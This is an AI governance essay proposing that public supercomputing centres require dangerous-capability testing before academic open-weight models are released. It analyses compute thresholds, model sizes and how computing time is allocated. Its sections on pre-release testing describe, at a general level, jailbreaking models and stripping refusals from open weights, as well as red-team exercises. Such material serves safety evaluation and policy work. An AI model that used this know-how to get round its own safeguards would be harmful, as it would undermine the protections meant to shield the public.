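# Public Supercomputing Centres as a Checkpoint for Testing Large Academic AI Models

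## Public supercomputers and the proposal to test models before release

A public supercomputing centre is a publicly funded body that runs a large shared computer, mainly for research. Climate scientists, physicists and chemists have used such machines for decades. More recently, academics have used them to train large language models, including some of the largest released by anyone outside a company. BigScience, an international collaboration, trained BLOOM on the French supercomputer Jean Zay in 2022. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on the Alps supercomputer and released it in 2025. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone may download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run or alter the model.

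Some AI governance researchers have proposed that large amounts of public computing time should come with obligations. A strict version of this idea is a testing condition, a clause in the terms of a project's computing time that requires the model to be tested for dangerous capabilities before the team releases it.

### Who runs a public supercomputer

Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, use the term "public compute" for any scheme that spends government money to give particular groups access to computing resources. Most of the large machines involve four parties. A funder pays for the machine, a host operates it, and an allocator, which may also be the host, decides who gets time on it. The user is a project team under a principal investigator, the researcher who answers for the project and its members. The team receives an allocation, which is an amount of computing time for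 a named project, with a stated purpose and period. The common unit is the GPU-hour, one graphics processor working for one hour.

Countries divide these roles differently, and often one body could write a testing condition but a different one would have to act on it.

IDRIS, the computing centre of the national research organisation CNRS, hosts the Jean Zay supercomputer at Orsay, south of Paris. GENCI, a separate company owned by the French state, research bodies and universities, buys the hardware and organises the calls for computing time. A French testing condition would probably come from GENCI and be handled by IDRIS.

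Alps belongs to CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre in Lugano, which is a unit of ETH Zurich. CSCS hosted the training of Apertus and also helped build the model. A centre with both roles would be checking its own work if it tested the model before release.

CSC, a non-profit company owned by the Finnish state and universities, hosts the LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint undertaking for funding supercomputers, allocates the Union's share of LUMI's time, which is about half. A consortium of European countries allocates the rest through national procedures. If only EuroHPC made testing a condition of access, a team could still get time through a national share without meeting that condition.

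Japan's Fugaku, in Kobe, has general-purpose processors and no GPUs, so its users count time in node-hours (a node is one of the machine's many computers). The research institute RIKEN hosts it, the science ministry funds it, and a foundation called RIST selects outside projects. RIKEN, the manufacturer Fujitsu and several universities were among those who built Fugaku-LLM, a Japanese language model from 2024, so here too the host helped build the model.

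The National Science Foundation launched the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot has no flagship machine of its own and instead brokers access to other organisations' machines. A researcher applies in one place and receives time on a university supercomputer, a national laboratory's machine or a company's cloud. FedScoop reported in 2022 that the task force planning NAIRR wanted a federated system behind a single portal, with a nongovernmental manager. If NAIRR adopted a testing condition, it could not enforce it by switching off a machine of its own, and many hosts with their own rules would have to honour it. But one clause at the portal could cover many machines at once, much as a EuroHPC clause could cover the Union's share of time on all the supercomputers it funds.

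### Testing before the weights go out

In dangerous capability testing, testers try to find out whether a model could give serious help with harms such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or act harmfully by itself. They may quiz the model on laboratory technique, have it attack deliberately vulnerable computer systems, or compare what novices achieve with and without its help. With an open-weight model, they should also retrain a copy to remove its refusals, since anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.

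A university cannot do all of this work. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because those evaluations depend on very sensitive knowledge. If that is right, a centre could require the tests but would need a state body to run those on national security.

The timing of a test matters because published copies of a model cannot be recalled, so a test that finds a problem after release can only serve as a warning. A company that instead keeps its model on its own servers and sells access through a programming interface (an API) can watch for misuse, add filters or withdraw the model. Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, drew this contrast for the British government in *Future of Compute Review* (2022). They warned that once a model is open-source,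 it is very difficult to monitor or control what people do with it.

They mentioned BLOOM, released the month before, only to show how much hardware a researcher needs to study such a model. Just running it takes more than 350 gigabytes of memory, and a suitable machine had cost over $199,000 at launch. That expense only slightly limits the misuse of very large open models, because people can rent the hardware.

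### Tiered access

The proposal took shape in the United States in the summer of 2022, when the NAIRR task force asked for comments on its interim report. *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) recommended "tiered access", in which projects undergo more review as they receive more compute.

A project with a small allocation would describe its plans and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR would spot-check that the team was using its time for the stated purpose. Developers with the largest allocations would follow the risk management framework that the US standards agency NIST was then drafting, and would go through an extended review with policies on future publication and use. Heim and Anderljung also suggested that NAIRR could look for problems in a large model by requiring external audits or red-team exercises,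 in which people attack the model to expose its faults. It could also open the model to a few dozen researchers first and pay a bounty for each flaw they found.

They suggested starting the tiers at a fraction of the compute used in the final training run of the most advanced systems. The fraction would differ by field, since leading protein-folding models need far less compute than leading language models. Final-run compute is a convenient measure because developers commonly report it, but it understates the compute used for the whole effort because it leaves out failed runs and experiments.

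The proposal comes close to a testing condition. Audits and red-teaming are the right kind of activity, and a publication policy would apply at the right time. But Heim and Anderljung did not ask for tests of weapons-related capabilities in particular, or propose that a bad result should block release. As a milder option, they suggested that NAIRR could host the finished model behind an API, so that academics could share their work without handing over the weights. That would be a serious concession for a team whose whole purpose is to release an open model.

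In July 2022, *Feedback on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Task Force's Interim Report* (Ho and King, 2022) set out Stanford's similar view that NAIRR should have a tiered model for reviewing proposals and their ethics.

The idea then reached Britain, where the government had commissioned an independent Future of Compute Review. Heim and Anderljung's submission, dated 5 August 2022, repeated the tiered access recommendation in shorter form, to apply if the review recommended a public compute fund. They expected regulatory burdens to grow with the capabilities of AI systems in any case, and saw public compute as one place to begin. Another submission, *Future of compute review* (2022), came from Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge colleague and two staff members of Anthropic.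 They asked first for more compute for academics, partly so that academics could scrutinise commercial models. They then asked the government to monitor and govern compute in tiers across all AI development, rather than only within a public facility as Heim and Anderljung had proposed.

The review, published in 2023, recommended a national AI Research Resource and gave the risks of compute-intensive AI a short paragraph. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, a joint reply by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, including several people behind the submissions, called this a missed opportunity and made four proposals. The first was tiered access, under which a team that wanted larger amounts of compute on the new public resource would have "to demonstrate responsible use or subject systems to external review or scrutiny". The other three were reports or licences for very large corporate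 training runs, identity checks on big customers of compute providers, and academic access to models that companies had already trained.

To reassure readers about the burden, the five signatories of the joint response wrote that the governance they had in mind need not affect most AI research, only the compute behind large general-purpose models "at leading companies". Taken literally, that excludes BLOOM and Apertus, and it is hard to reconcile with the response's first recommendation, which concerns a facility for academics. The signatories may have expected very few projects to reach the upper tiers of a public resource. Whether that would be true depends on how large the academic models are and where the threshold is set.

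### What a compute provider can do

Heim returned to the question two years later with a larger group, focusing mainly on commercial data centres. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that firms which supply computing power should act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. They describe four roles for such a firm: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. A public centre can fill some of these roles more easily than a cloud company.

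A securer protects the model and the data around it, for example by preventing theft of the weights while they are stored in the data centre. If a team plans to publish its model, this job lasts only from the first checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during or after training) until release. Testing would also happen in those weeks, so a leak then would defeat its purpose.

Record keeping is the role that best suits a public centre. Heim and colleagues describe logs of who used how much compute, which would let investigators trace a harmful model to its maker after an incident. A cloud company has billing data, while a public centre usually has the principal investigator's name and a written account of what the time is for, and often the opinions of scientific reviewers.

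As a verifier, a provider checks that customers' reports are true. If a government required developers to report training runs above a certain size, the provider could compare each report with actual usage. Heim and colleagues think providers can already do much of this, including confirming identities, distinguishing large training runs from other work, and estimating how many operations a run used. But they concede that without direct access to a customer's code and data, a provider cannot currently confirm that the customer ran a particular evaluation, which is central to enforcing a testing condition.

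For a commercial cloud, that gap is a problem of trade secrets. A public centre can avoid much of the problem by asking users for information. Under the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI, a British national AI supercomputer, users must supply information about their material when the university reasonably requests it to verify compliance. A clause like this would cover a signed report from an outside tester, so the centre's staff would not have to read any code.

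A compute provider acting as an enforcer withholds compute from those who break the rules. Heim and colleagues give the example of a provider that refuses to start a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. They add that providers could write safety requirements into their own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law. A testing condition would be very nearly the same thing. They rate closing an account as highly feasible, but think controlling a particular model is impossible for now without access to code or data. A public centre also faces the problem that closing an account hurts a team in the middle of training far more than one that has finished and copied its weights elsewhere.

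The proposal to test models before release extends an argument by Heim and colleagues, who address large corporations at the frontier of AI and want smaller users left alone. Their insistence that a company should not escape oversight by calling its use of its own machines "internal" also applies well to public centres. CSCS and RIKEN are in a similar position to such a company, because they helped develop Apertus and Fugaku-LLM, respectively, on their own supercomputers.

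### Compute as a rough proxy

Every version of the proposal so far sorts projects by compute, and the main objection is that compute predicts danger poorly. Hooker (2024) argues that compute thresholds, as governments now apply them, are shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker says that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict what abilities appear at a given scale.

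In 2022, Heim and Anderljung argued for using compute as the criterion partly because models tend to perform better with more of it, and a more capable model can do more good and more harm. The alternatives also looked worse, since nobody had an agreed measure of data quality and the eventual uses of a general model are hard to foresee. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds practical reasons: outsiders can detect a large computing cluster, its owner can exclude people from it, and people can measure how much computation it does. Public centres have a further reason, because they must allocate computing time before the model exists, when the size of the request is about the only firm figure in the application.

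Turning the request into training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model, takes one line:

training compute ≈ GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

The largest award in the *AI open access call* (2026) from UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, was 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. Each of the machine's processors can perform at most roughly 10^15 operations a second. A team that achieved 40 per cent of that speed and used the whole award on a single run would reach about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that level would take some 7 million GPU-hours on the same assumptions, and the indicative budget for the entire call was 8 million. A centre that used the EU threshold would therefore test almost nothing. Heim and Anderljung's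 "fraction" of the state of the art would allow a lower threshold.

One of its opponents' own examples supports the objection. To show that people can misuse a harmless tool, Heim and Anderljung cited researchers who had reversed the aim of a drug-discovery system and obtained designs for new toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical warfare agents. Such a specialised system needs very little compute compared with language models, and it would have passed through the bottom tier with a signature and a spot check. Sastry and colleagues list narrow, low-compute models with dangerous capabilities among the limits of the whole approach. They also list progress in algorithms and hardware, which means that a fixed FLOP threshold lets through more capable models each year.

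Heim and Leonie Koessler had addressed this objection two months before Hooker's essay. Their *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) grants that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and says regulators should not use it alone to choose safeguards. It proposes using compute only as a first filter, to select models for notification, evaluation and risk assessment. The results would then determine what follows. The paper also recommends that regulators revise the thresholds and add other measures over time.

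This answers half of the objection. A harmless model that the filter wrongly catches only has to go through a round of tests, which is probably bearable for a project with a million GPU-hours. But a dangerous model that the filter misses never reaches the later steps. A public centre could catch some of these models, because it knows each project's purpose as well as its size and could flag a small project on toxicology or virus design. Heim and Anderljung suggested something similar in 2022, with stricter requirements for sensitive fields regardless of compute. A project that conceals its purpose, or adapts someone else's open model with a small allocation, would still get through.

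### What became of the proposal in the UK

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) now offers time on Isambard-AI at Bristol and Zenith at Cambridge, but does not require users to test models before release. The government plans to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, according to its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025).

AIRR sorts applicants by size. Its Rapid Access route gives small and medium-sized companies up to 20,000 GPU-hours, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, while the 2026 open access call started at 50,000. Promising startups can get up to a million GPU-hours through the government's Sovereign AI unit, which carries out due diligence on them and expects them to obey the law, according to its *Offer Beyond Investment*. The bigger awards mostly require proof that the team can use the time. On one route, described in UKRI's *AIRR Innovator route*, a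 project receives its full award only after showing that its plans are feasible and will scale. Since this route already holds back compute until a team meets a condition, adding a second condition about safety would not require much new design.

The closest match to the 2022 proposal is one of the open access call's four criteria, which covers ethical or responsible research and how applicants will manage it. Applicants score this criterion when they review one another's proposals for UKRI. UKRI and the business and science ministry, not the host, then make the final decision. Neither the call, nor Bristol's Access Terms, nor the funder's conditions in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* require models to be tested for dangerous capabilities before release.

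Schedule 1 shows how a clause in UKRI's grant terms could apply to users. The grant terms bind the university, and the Access Terms forbid users to do anything that would put the university in breach of them, so one sentence added to the grant terms would reach every user. The grant terms already make UKRI and the university jointly responsible for spotting ethical issues in "the Project", but they define the Project as buying the machine, running it and managing access to it, and expressly exclude users' research on it.

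AI safety research is one of the official purposes of Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, and the 2025 roadmap guarantees the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, dedicated compute for evaluating and red-teaming models. But none of the roadmap's ten actions requires a team that trains a model on AIRR to submit it to the institute. Davies and Vipra recommended in 2025 that governments explore conditions on access to public compute, but their aim was to stop large companies from capturing the benefits.

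In the University of Bristol's conference schedule, *IS26 long programme*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London presents Nightingale-AI as an AIRR flagship effort to build open foundation models for medicine. Heim and Anderljung had singled out health care as one of two fields for stricter requirements. Isambard-AI's users do accept a duty to disseminate the useful results of their research to the public.

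## How large and capable the models are, and what testing they had

Whether a testing condition would have caught anything so far depends first on the size of the models. Developers of open models usually publish two numbers from which anyone can estimate training compute, whatever machine did the work:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights, and tokens are the word fragments a model reads in training. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The shortcut leaves out some smaller computations. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on any one token, so only those parameters are counted.

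### From BLOOM to Apertus

*BLOOM* (Le Scao et al., 2022) describes a model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience trained it on about 366 billion tokens, so the shortcut gives 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. This fits the roughly 1.08 million GPU-hours on Jean Zay that Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2022) counted when they measured BLOOM's carbon footprint. The two figures imply that each processor averaged about a third of its rated top speed, which is normal for a long run.

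The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the shortcut. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, wrote a short program that adds up the model's main operations and got 6.74 × 10^24, about 7 per cent more. They put the main run at around 6 million GPU-hours, which again works out at just under a third of peak speed. The 40 per cent of peak assumed in the Isambard-AI example earlier is therefore a little high. At the speed Apertus achieved, a team would need about 9 million GPU-hours to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, rather than 7 million.

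Apertus also comes in a smaller version with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text. This version took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, nearly twice as much as BLOOM, although BLOOM has 22 times as many parameters. A centre that set its threshold by parameter count would wrongly rank BLOOM above the smaller Apertus model.

Fugaku-LLM is much smaller than BLOOM, with 13 billion parameters. It was trained on about 380 billion tokens using 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of BLOOM's training compute.

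The Latvian language technology company Tilde used LUMI to train TildeOpen, a model for European languages released in 2025. The model has 30 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. TildeOpen is not an academic model, because Tilde is a company, but a condition attached to public computing time would still cover it. According to LUMI's announcement, four start-ups chosen from 94 proposals won a total of 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and the Italian machine Leonardo, and the organisers expected them to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their findings. Tilde's share was 2 million GPU-hours. If it spent all of them on this model, it got about a sixth as many FLOP from each GPU-hour on LUMI as Apertus got on Alps. A threshold written in GPU-hours would therefore need a different value for each machine.

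| Model | Machine | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku-LLM (2024) | Fugaku | 13 billion | 380 billion | 3.0 × 10^22 |
| TildeOpen (2025) | LUMI | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| BLOOM (2022) | Jean Zay | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Apertus 8B (2025) | Alps | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Alps | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
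| Apertus 1.5 70B (2026) | Alps | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 |

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered none of these models. At 10^24 it would have covered only the two 70-billion-parameter versions of Apertus, and at 10^23 every model except Fugaku-LLM.

The figure in the last row of the table depends on which training is counted. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained the 2025 model on another 2 trillion tokens of text, images and audio, which added about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. (Images and audio enter this model as ordinary tokens, so the shortcut still works.) If CSCS had counted only the new training, it would have recorded about an eighth of the compute that went into the finished model. Finnish researchers did something similar on LUMI in 2023, when they trained BLOOM's published weights on another 40 billion tokens, partly in Finnish. This added about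 4 × 10^22 FLOP to a 176-billion-parameter model. A sensible rule would include the compute that went into the starting weights, which is easy to add when the original developers have published their figures.

Companies train their largest models with far more compute than academic projects use, and the gap has grown. Google's PaLM, from the same year as BLOOM, used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, six to seven times as much as BLOOM. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, nearly six times what Apertus used a year later. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released two months before Apertus, which is roughly 75 times the Apertus figure. The leading companies now rarely publish their training compute, so comparisons with their 2026 models would be guesswork.

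### What the models can do

BLOOM was weak even at general tasks. Its first attempt was right about 15 per cent of the time on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and a model at that level is not going to write working attack software.

Apertus is better, but it scores lower than some models trained with similar or less compute. Its developers' tests included GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 30.6 per cent. In the same tests, Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with the same number of parameters and about the same training compute, scored 59.6 per cent. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 42.6 per cent with around a quarter of the compute.

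Some of this gap comes from the project's principles. Apertus is "fully open", meaning that its training data, code and weights are all public, and the team dropped material from websites that had opted out of AI crawling. About 40 per cent of the training text was in languages other than English. But OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model from the US nonprofit Ai2, scored 35.0 on GPQA with about a sixth of the compute. The larger Apertus model also barely improved in the last phase of training, when models usually improve sharply. The team's main hypothesis is that they had set the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) too low, but their schedule was too tight to test this.

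Apertus 1.5 was released in July 2026. Xu and colleagues found improvements on nearly every benchmark. The models now accept images and audio, use software tools more reliably, and have an optional thinking mode for reasoning before they answer. This mode raised the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. The smaller model leads fully open models of its size on knowledge and instruction following, and it also beat every open-weight model in the comparison on instruction following. But Xu and colleagues accept that fully open models in general still trail open-weight ones.

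Users of the first version saw a similar gap. Liip, a Swiss web agency, runs chatbots that answer from a set of source documents, and it scores every answer. In the first half of 2026, it rated 40.2 per cent of Apertus 1.0's answers as good, against 70.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024. The comparison is rough because the two models served different traffic. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads but finds that weaknesses on key tasks still hold the model back.

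Apertus is much less capable than the strongest open-weight models. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released two months before the first Apertus, scored about 75 per cent on a harder selection of GPQA questions, and the leading open-weight models of late 2026 are well ahead of Kimi K2. Kimi K2 is a mixture of experts with a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion per token. It was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what Apertus used.

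Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, said in the CSCS announcement (2026) that the project does not aim to compete with private companies' frontier models. It aims to provide a trustworthy base that others can build on, and the team plans regular and more capable releases. Public AI, which offers the model internationally, says in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that Apertus 2 is months away rather than years.

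### What the developers tested before release

BigScience evaluated BLOOM mostly on ordinary language tasks such as answering questions, translating, summarising and writing code. The only social harm it examined closely was bias. For this it used pairs of sentences, in English and in French, that differ only in the group they mention, and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped one. It did not test whether the model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which hardly anyone tested for in 2022.

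The developers of Fugaku-LLM announced their model in May 2024 with scores for Japanese conversation and did not mention tests for dangerous capabilities. Tilde released TildeOpen as a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions, and told users that it had no safety training either. Base models are hard to test because they often fail to answer questions they could answer after a little more training.

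The Apertus team did far more testing, and took particular care over memorisation because they had promised to respect the owners of their training data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from Project Gutenberg's free e-books in the training data, repeating some of them up to 128 times. They then gave the finished model the start of a passage and measured how closely it reproduced the rest. The match was generally no better than for passages it had never seen. The model reproduced the text largely word for word in 22 of 10,672 probes, all from much-copied texts such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays.

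The team used standard benchmarks to test Apertus for bias and toxicity. It scored about the same as other fully open models on stereotypes, rarely produced toxic text unprompted, and was worse than every open-weight model tested at recognising veiled hate speech. These results matter for a public chatbot, but they don't measure weapons risk.

HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, some of them wrapped in a jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's refusals). Its eight categories include biological weapons, chemical weapons and cybercrime. The larger Apertus model complied with about 10 per cent of direct requests and 36 per cent of those with human-written jailbreaks. The team published only totals, so readers can't tell how it did on biological weapons alone. Even a breakdown would reveal little about the model's ability to help with such weapons,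 because HarmBench measures willingness, and a model can agree to help and then give useless advice.

The team wrote that safety has to come from the model lacking dangerous knowledge, because users can remove its refusals. They therefore jailbroke the model before testing it manually on weapons. One test checked whether it could give useful instructions for improvised chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It produced fragments that might alarm a layperson, but nothing complete or specific enough to be more useful than other quickly available sources. The team also described procedures that experts know to be dangerous and asked the model what would result. In every language tested, it gave only generic warnings and did not say that the procedures could produce a weapon. A similar check on military tactics found nothing detailed enough to be useful.

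This was a real test for dangerous capabilities, which a university team ran voluntarily. The team treated a bad result as a possible reason to delay release, and concluded that they had found nothing that would have warranted a delay. However, the test is weak evidence. The published account gives no number of questions, score or pass mark, and names no outside tester. The imagined attacker is "moderately sophisticated" and works with household materials, which leaves out a trained biologist who needs help with one hard step. The team jailbroke the model but did not retrain it on specialist material, as a determined user could. They also relied on the model's ignorance, but the filters they describe for the training data targeted personal information, toxic language and the content of unwilling website owners, not hazardous science.

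Cyberattacks got less attention. HarmBench has a cybercrime category, and the team's own list of risky prompts includes some about breaking into networks, but both test whether the model refuses. The main safety sections and the account of manual testing for Apertus 1.0 don't describe any test of whether the model could find or exploit a flaw in a computer system.

The list of safety benchmarks grew for version 1.5. *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the documentation Swiss AI released with the weights on 24 July 2026, lists five benchmarks under safety and bias. Four concern stereotypes, toxic language or jailbreaks in several languages. The fifth, WMDP, uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It measures what a model knows, whether or not the model would normally refuse to answer. A score near random guessing is fairly reassuring,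 though a high score doesn't show that a model could guide someone through an attack.

Swiss AI gave no scores in that documentation and promised a technical report in the following weeks. In the report, published in October, Xu and colleagues list manual tests done before release in nine areas, including mass-casualty weapons, dual use and insurgency, and offensive cybersecurity, which is new since the first version. The nine areas take up about three pages, so these are still spot checks. The order of publication would matter under a testing condition, because the weights had been public for more than two months by the time outsiders could read about the tests.

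Besides the finished models, Xu and colleagues released the base models and copies saved at several stages of later training, so that researchers can see what each stage changed. A testing condition that covered only the final chatbot would miss these checkpoints, some of which have had less training to refuse harmful requests.

A testing condition would almost certainly not have stopped any of these releases. BLOOM was not capable enough to fail, and the Apertus team's own limited results are consistent with a model that scores a few points above guessing on graduate-level science. But the condition would have put scores, a named tester and a date on record before release, giving the next version a baseline for comparison.

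### Whether small models are safe

General-purpose academic models mostly haven't needed testing so far, because they are far behind the leading models and anyone who wants help with a weapon can download something better. But this reasoning relies on size, which is a poor predictor of ability. A testing threshold set just below Apertus's training compute would have covered Apertus but missed Kimi K2, which is more capable.

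A model that is weak overall can still be the best available at one task, and an evaluator who looks only at general rankings would not think to check for the risks that come with it. Apertus translates Romansh, a Swiss language with tens of thousands of speakers, better than Llama 3.3 70B does. The Apertus team saw that this strength could also help someone produce propaganda in languages that other models handle poorly, and tested for it. Common detection tools consistently caught the model's text in the languages the team tried, and human readers could spot its mistakes in the rarest languages, so the team judged the risk acceptable.

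Training compute also does not reflect much of what happens late in development. The thinking mode of Apertus 1.5 came mostly from additional training that was small compared with the trillions of tokens before it. A small model can also learn from text that a stronger model has written. Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, learned partly from text produced by GPT-4 models, and its compute total does not include the compute behind those models. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice BLOOM's total. On a broad test of academic knowledge, it came within two points of the original GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

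Even without such help, the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In a trial with 3-billion-parameter models, for example, Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the Apertus design learned as much as a standard Llama-style one using 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens.

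If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, matching the March 2023 version of GPT-4 would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026, almost exactly the amount used to train BLOOM. The plausible range runs from slightly more than the compute used for Fugaku-LLM to a third of that used for Apertus.

GPT-4 itself was not very dangerous. In early 2024, OpenAI tested 100 biologists and students and found that it improved their answers about making biological threats mildly at most. Concern grew with later models, and in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Anthropic has not published that model's training compute. If it was 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an Apertus-sized compute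 budget would be enough to reach the same ability around the end of 2027, with a plausible range of early 2027 to late 2029.

There are reasons to expect academics to be slower than that. Apertus's developers got much less out of their compute than Meta did. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the measured progress comes from methods that help mainly at large scale, and that efficiency has improved far more slowly for small models. If companies keep publishing the weights of strong models, then by the time an academic model reaches a dangerous level, equally dangerous models will probably already be available to download. Blocking the academic model would then protect people very little.

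That last argument fails for specialised biological models, because a particular model may exist only at a public centre. In 2022, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and their partners built GenSLMs, a family of models that process genes instead of words. They trained the models on more than 110 million gene sequences from bacteria and similar microbes, then on about 1.5 million genomes of the virus that causes Covid-19 (Zvyagin, Brace and colleagues, *GenSLMs*, 2022). They ran part of the training on Argonne's public supercomputer Polaris. They wanted to spot worrying new variants early.

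All the GenSLMs training runs together took about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.5% of BLOOM's total. Alps could do that much computation in 22 minutes at the speed Apertus reached on 4,096 of its processors. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models. That threshold was 10^23 FLOP, about 60 times the GenSLMs total.

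Nobody has shown that GenSLMs could help anyone make a dangerous virus, and making a working pathogen takes much more than a generated sequence. In 2025, however, King and colleagues at Stanford University and the nonprofit Arc Institute showed that the general approach works by using two genome models called Evo to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. Training the smaller model took on the order of 10^22 FLOP, less than Fugaku-LLM took.

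What such a model can do depends heavily on its training data. As a precaution, the developers of the larger one, Evo 2, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of that data. Black and colleagues (2025) then trained the published weights on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model got better at predicting human viruses it had not seen and identified some coronavirus mutations that evade immunity, though only slightly better than chance. The risk from that work is therefore small for now, but the work used only a small dataset and very little compute.

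Biological projects run on the same machines as the language models. In 2024 an Argonne-led team ran a protein-design system on five supercomputers, including Alps and Leonardo, at more than 10^18 operations a second on each. A centre would learn more about such a project by asking which organisms are in the training data than by looking at the number of GPU-hours requested.

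## How computing time is granted and what users must agree to

A centre will learn what is in a project's training data only if somebody asks, and the process for granting computing time offers several chances to ask. EuroHPC's track for AI research is a good example because it uses one procedure for machines in several countries.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) is open to scientists who use AI models in their research, including foundation models and large language models. Teams can apply at any time, and EuroHPC evaluated proposals after each of six deadlines in 2026. Successful teams get access within a month of the deadline and keep it for six months. Under its *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), EuroHPC can give this track up to 25 per cent of its share of computing time.

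Awards of this kind have been too small to train a model like BLOOM. In 2024, the track's predecessor gave each successful team a fixed amount, which was 32,000 node-hours on the Spanish machine MareNostrum 5. Each node has four GPUs, so this was 128,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP at a third of peak speed. Training BLOOM took more than twice as much computation. But the award would have been enough to train GenSLMs, Argonne's gene models, about 90 times. Teams that need more can apply for Extreme Scale access, which lasts a year. A decision can take six months, according to *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from the Czech national supercomputing centre, IT4Innovations.

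### From proposal to final report

EuroHPC JU (2024) published every step in granting computing time under the previous track. The current call keeps the technical review, the expert review and the three criteria.

A team first fills in an online form and attaches a document describing the project's scope and plan. The principal investigator needs an employment contract that runs for at least three months after the allocation ends, so somebody remains answerable after the last job has run. Safety questions would add the least work at this stage, because the team is already describing its project. EuroHPC could ask whose weights the team will start from, what data it will add, whether it plans to release the model, and who will test it first.

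EuroHPC's peer-review office then checks the paperwork and rejects proposals with administrative faults, but teams can reapply at a later deadline. The office would need no expertise in biology or computer security to reject an application that left the testing plan blank.

Next, the host of the chosen machine decides whether the project is technically feasible, and can reject it outright. The host is also best able to work out how much training compute a request for computing time represents, because it knows how many operations its processors perform in an hour. It could flag any project above a compute threshold at this point.

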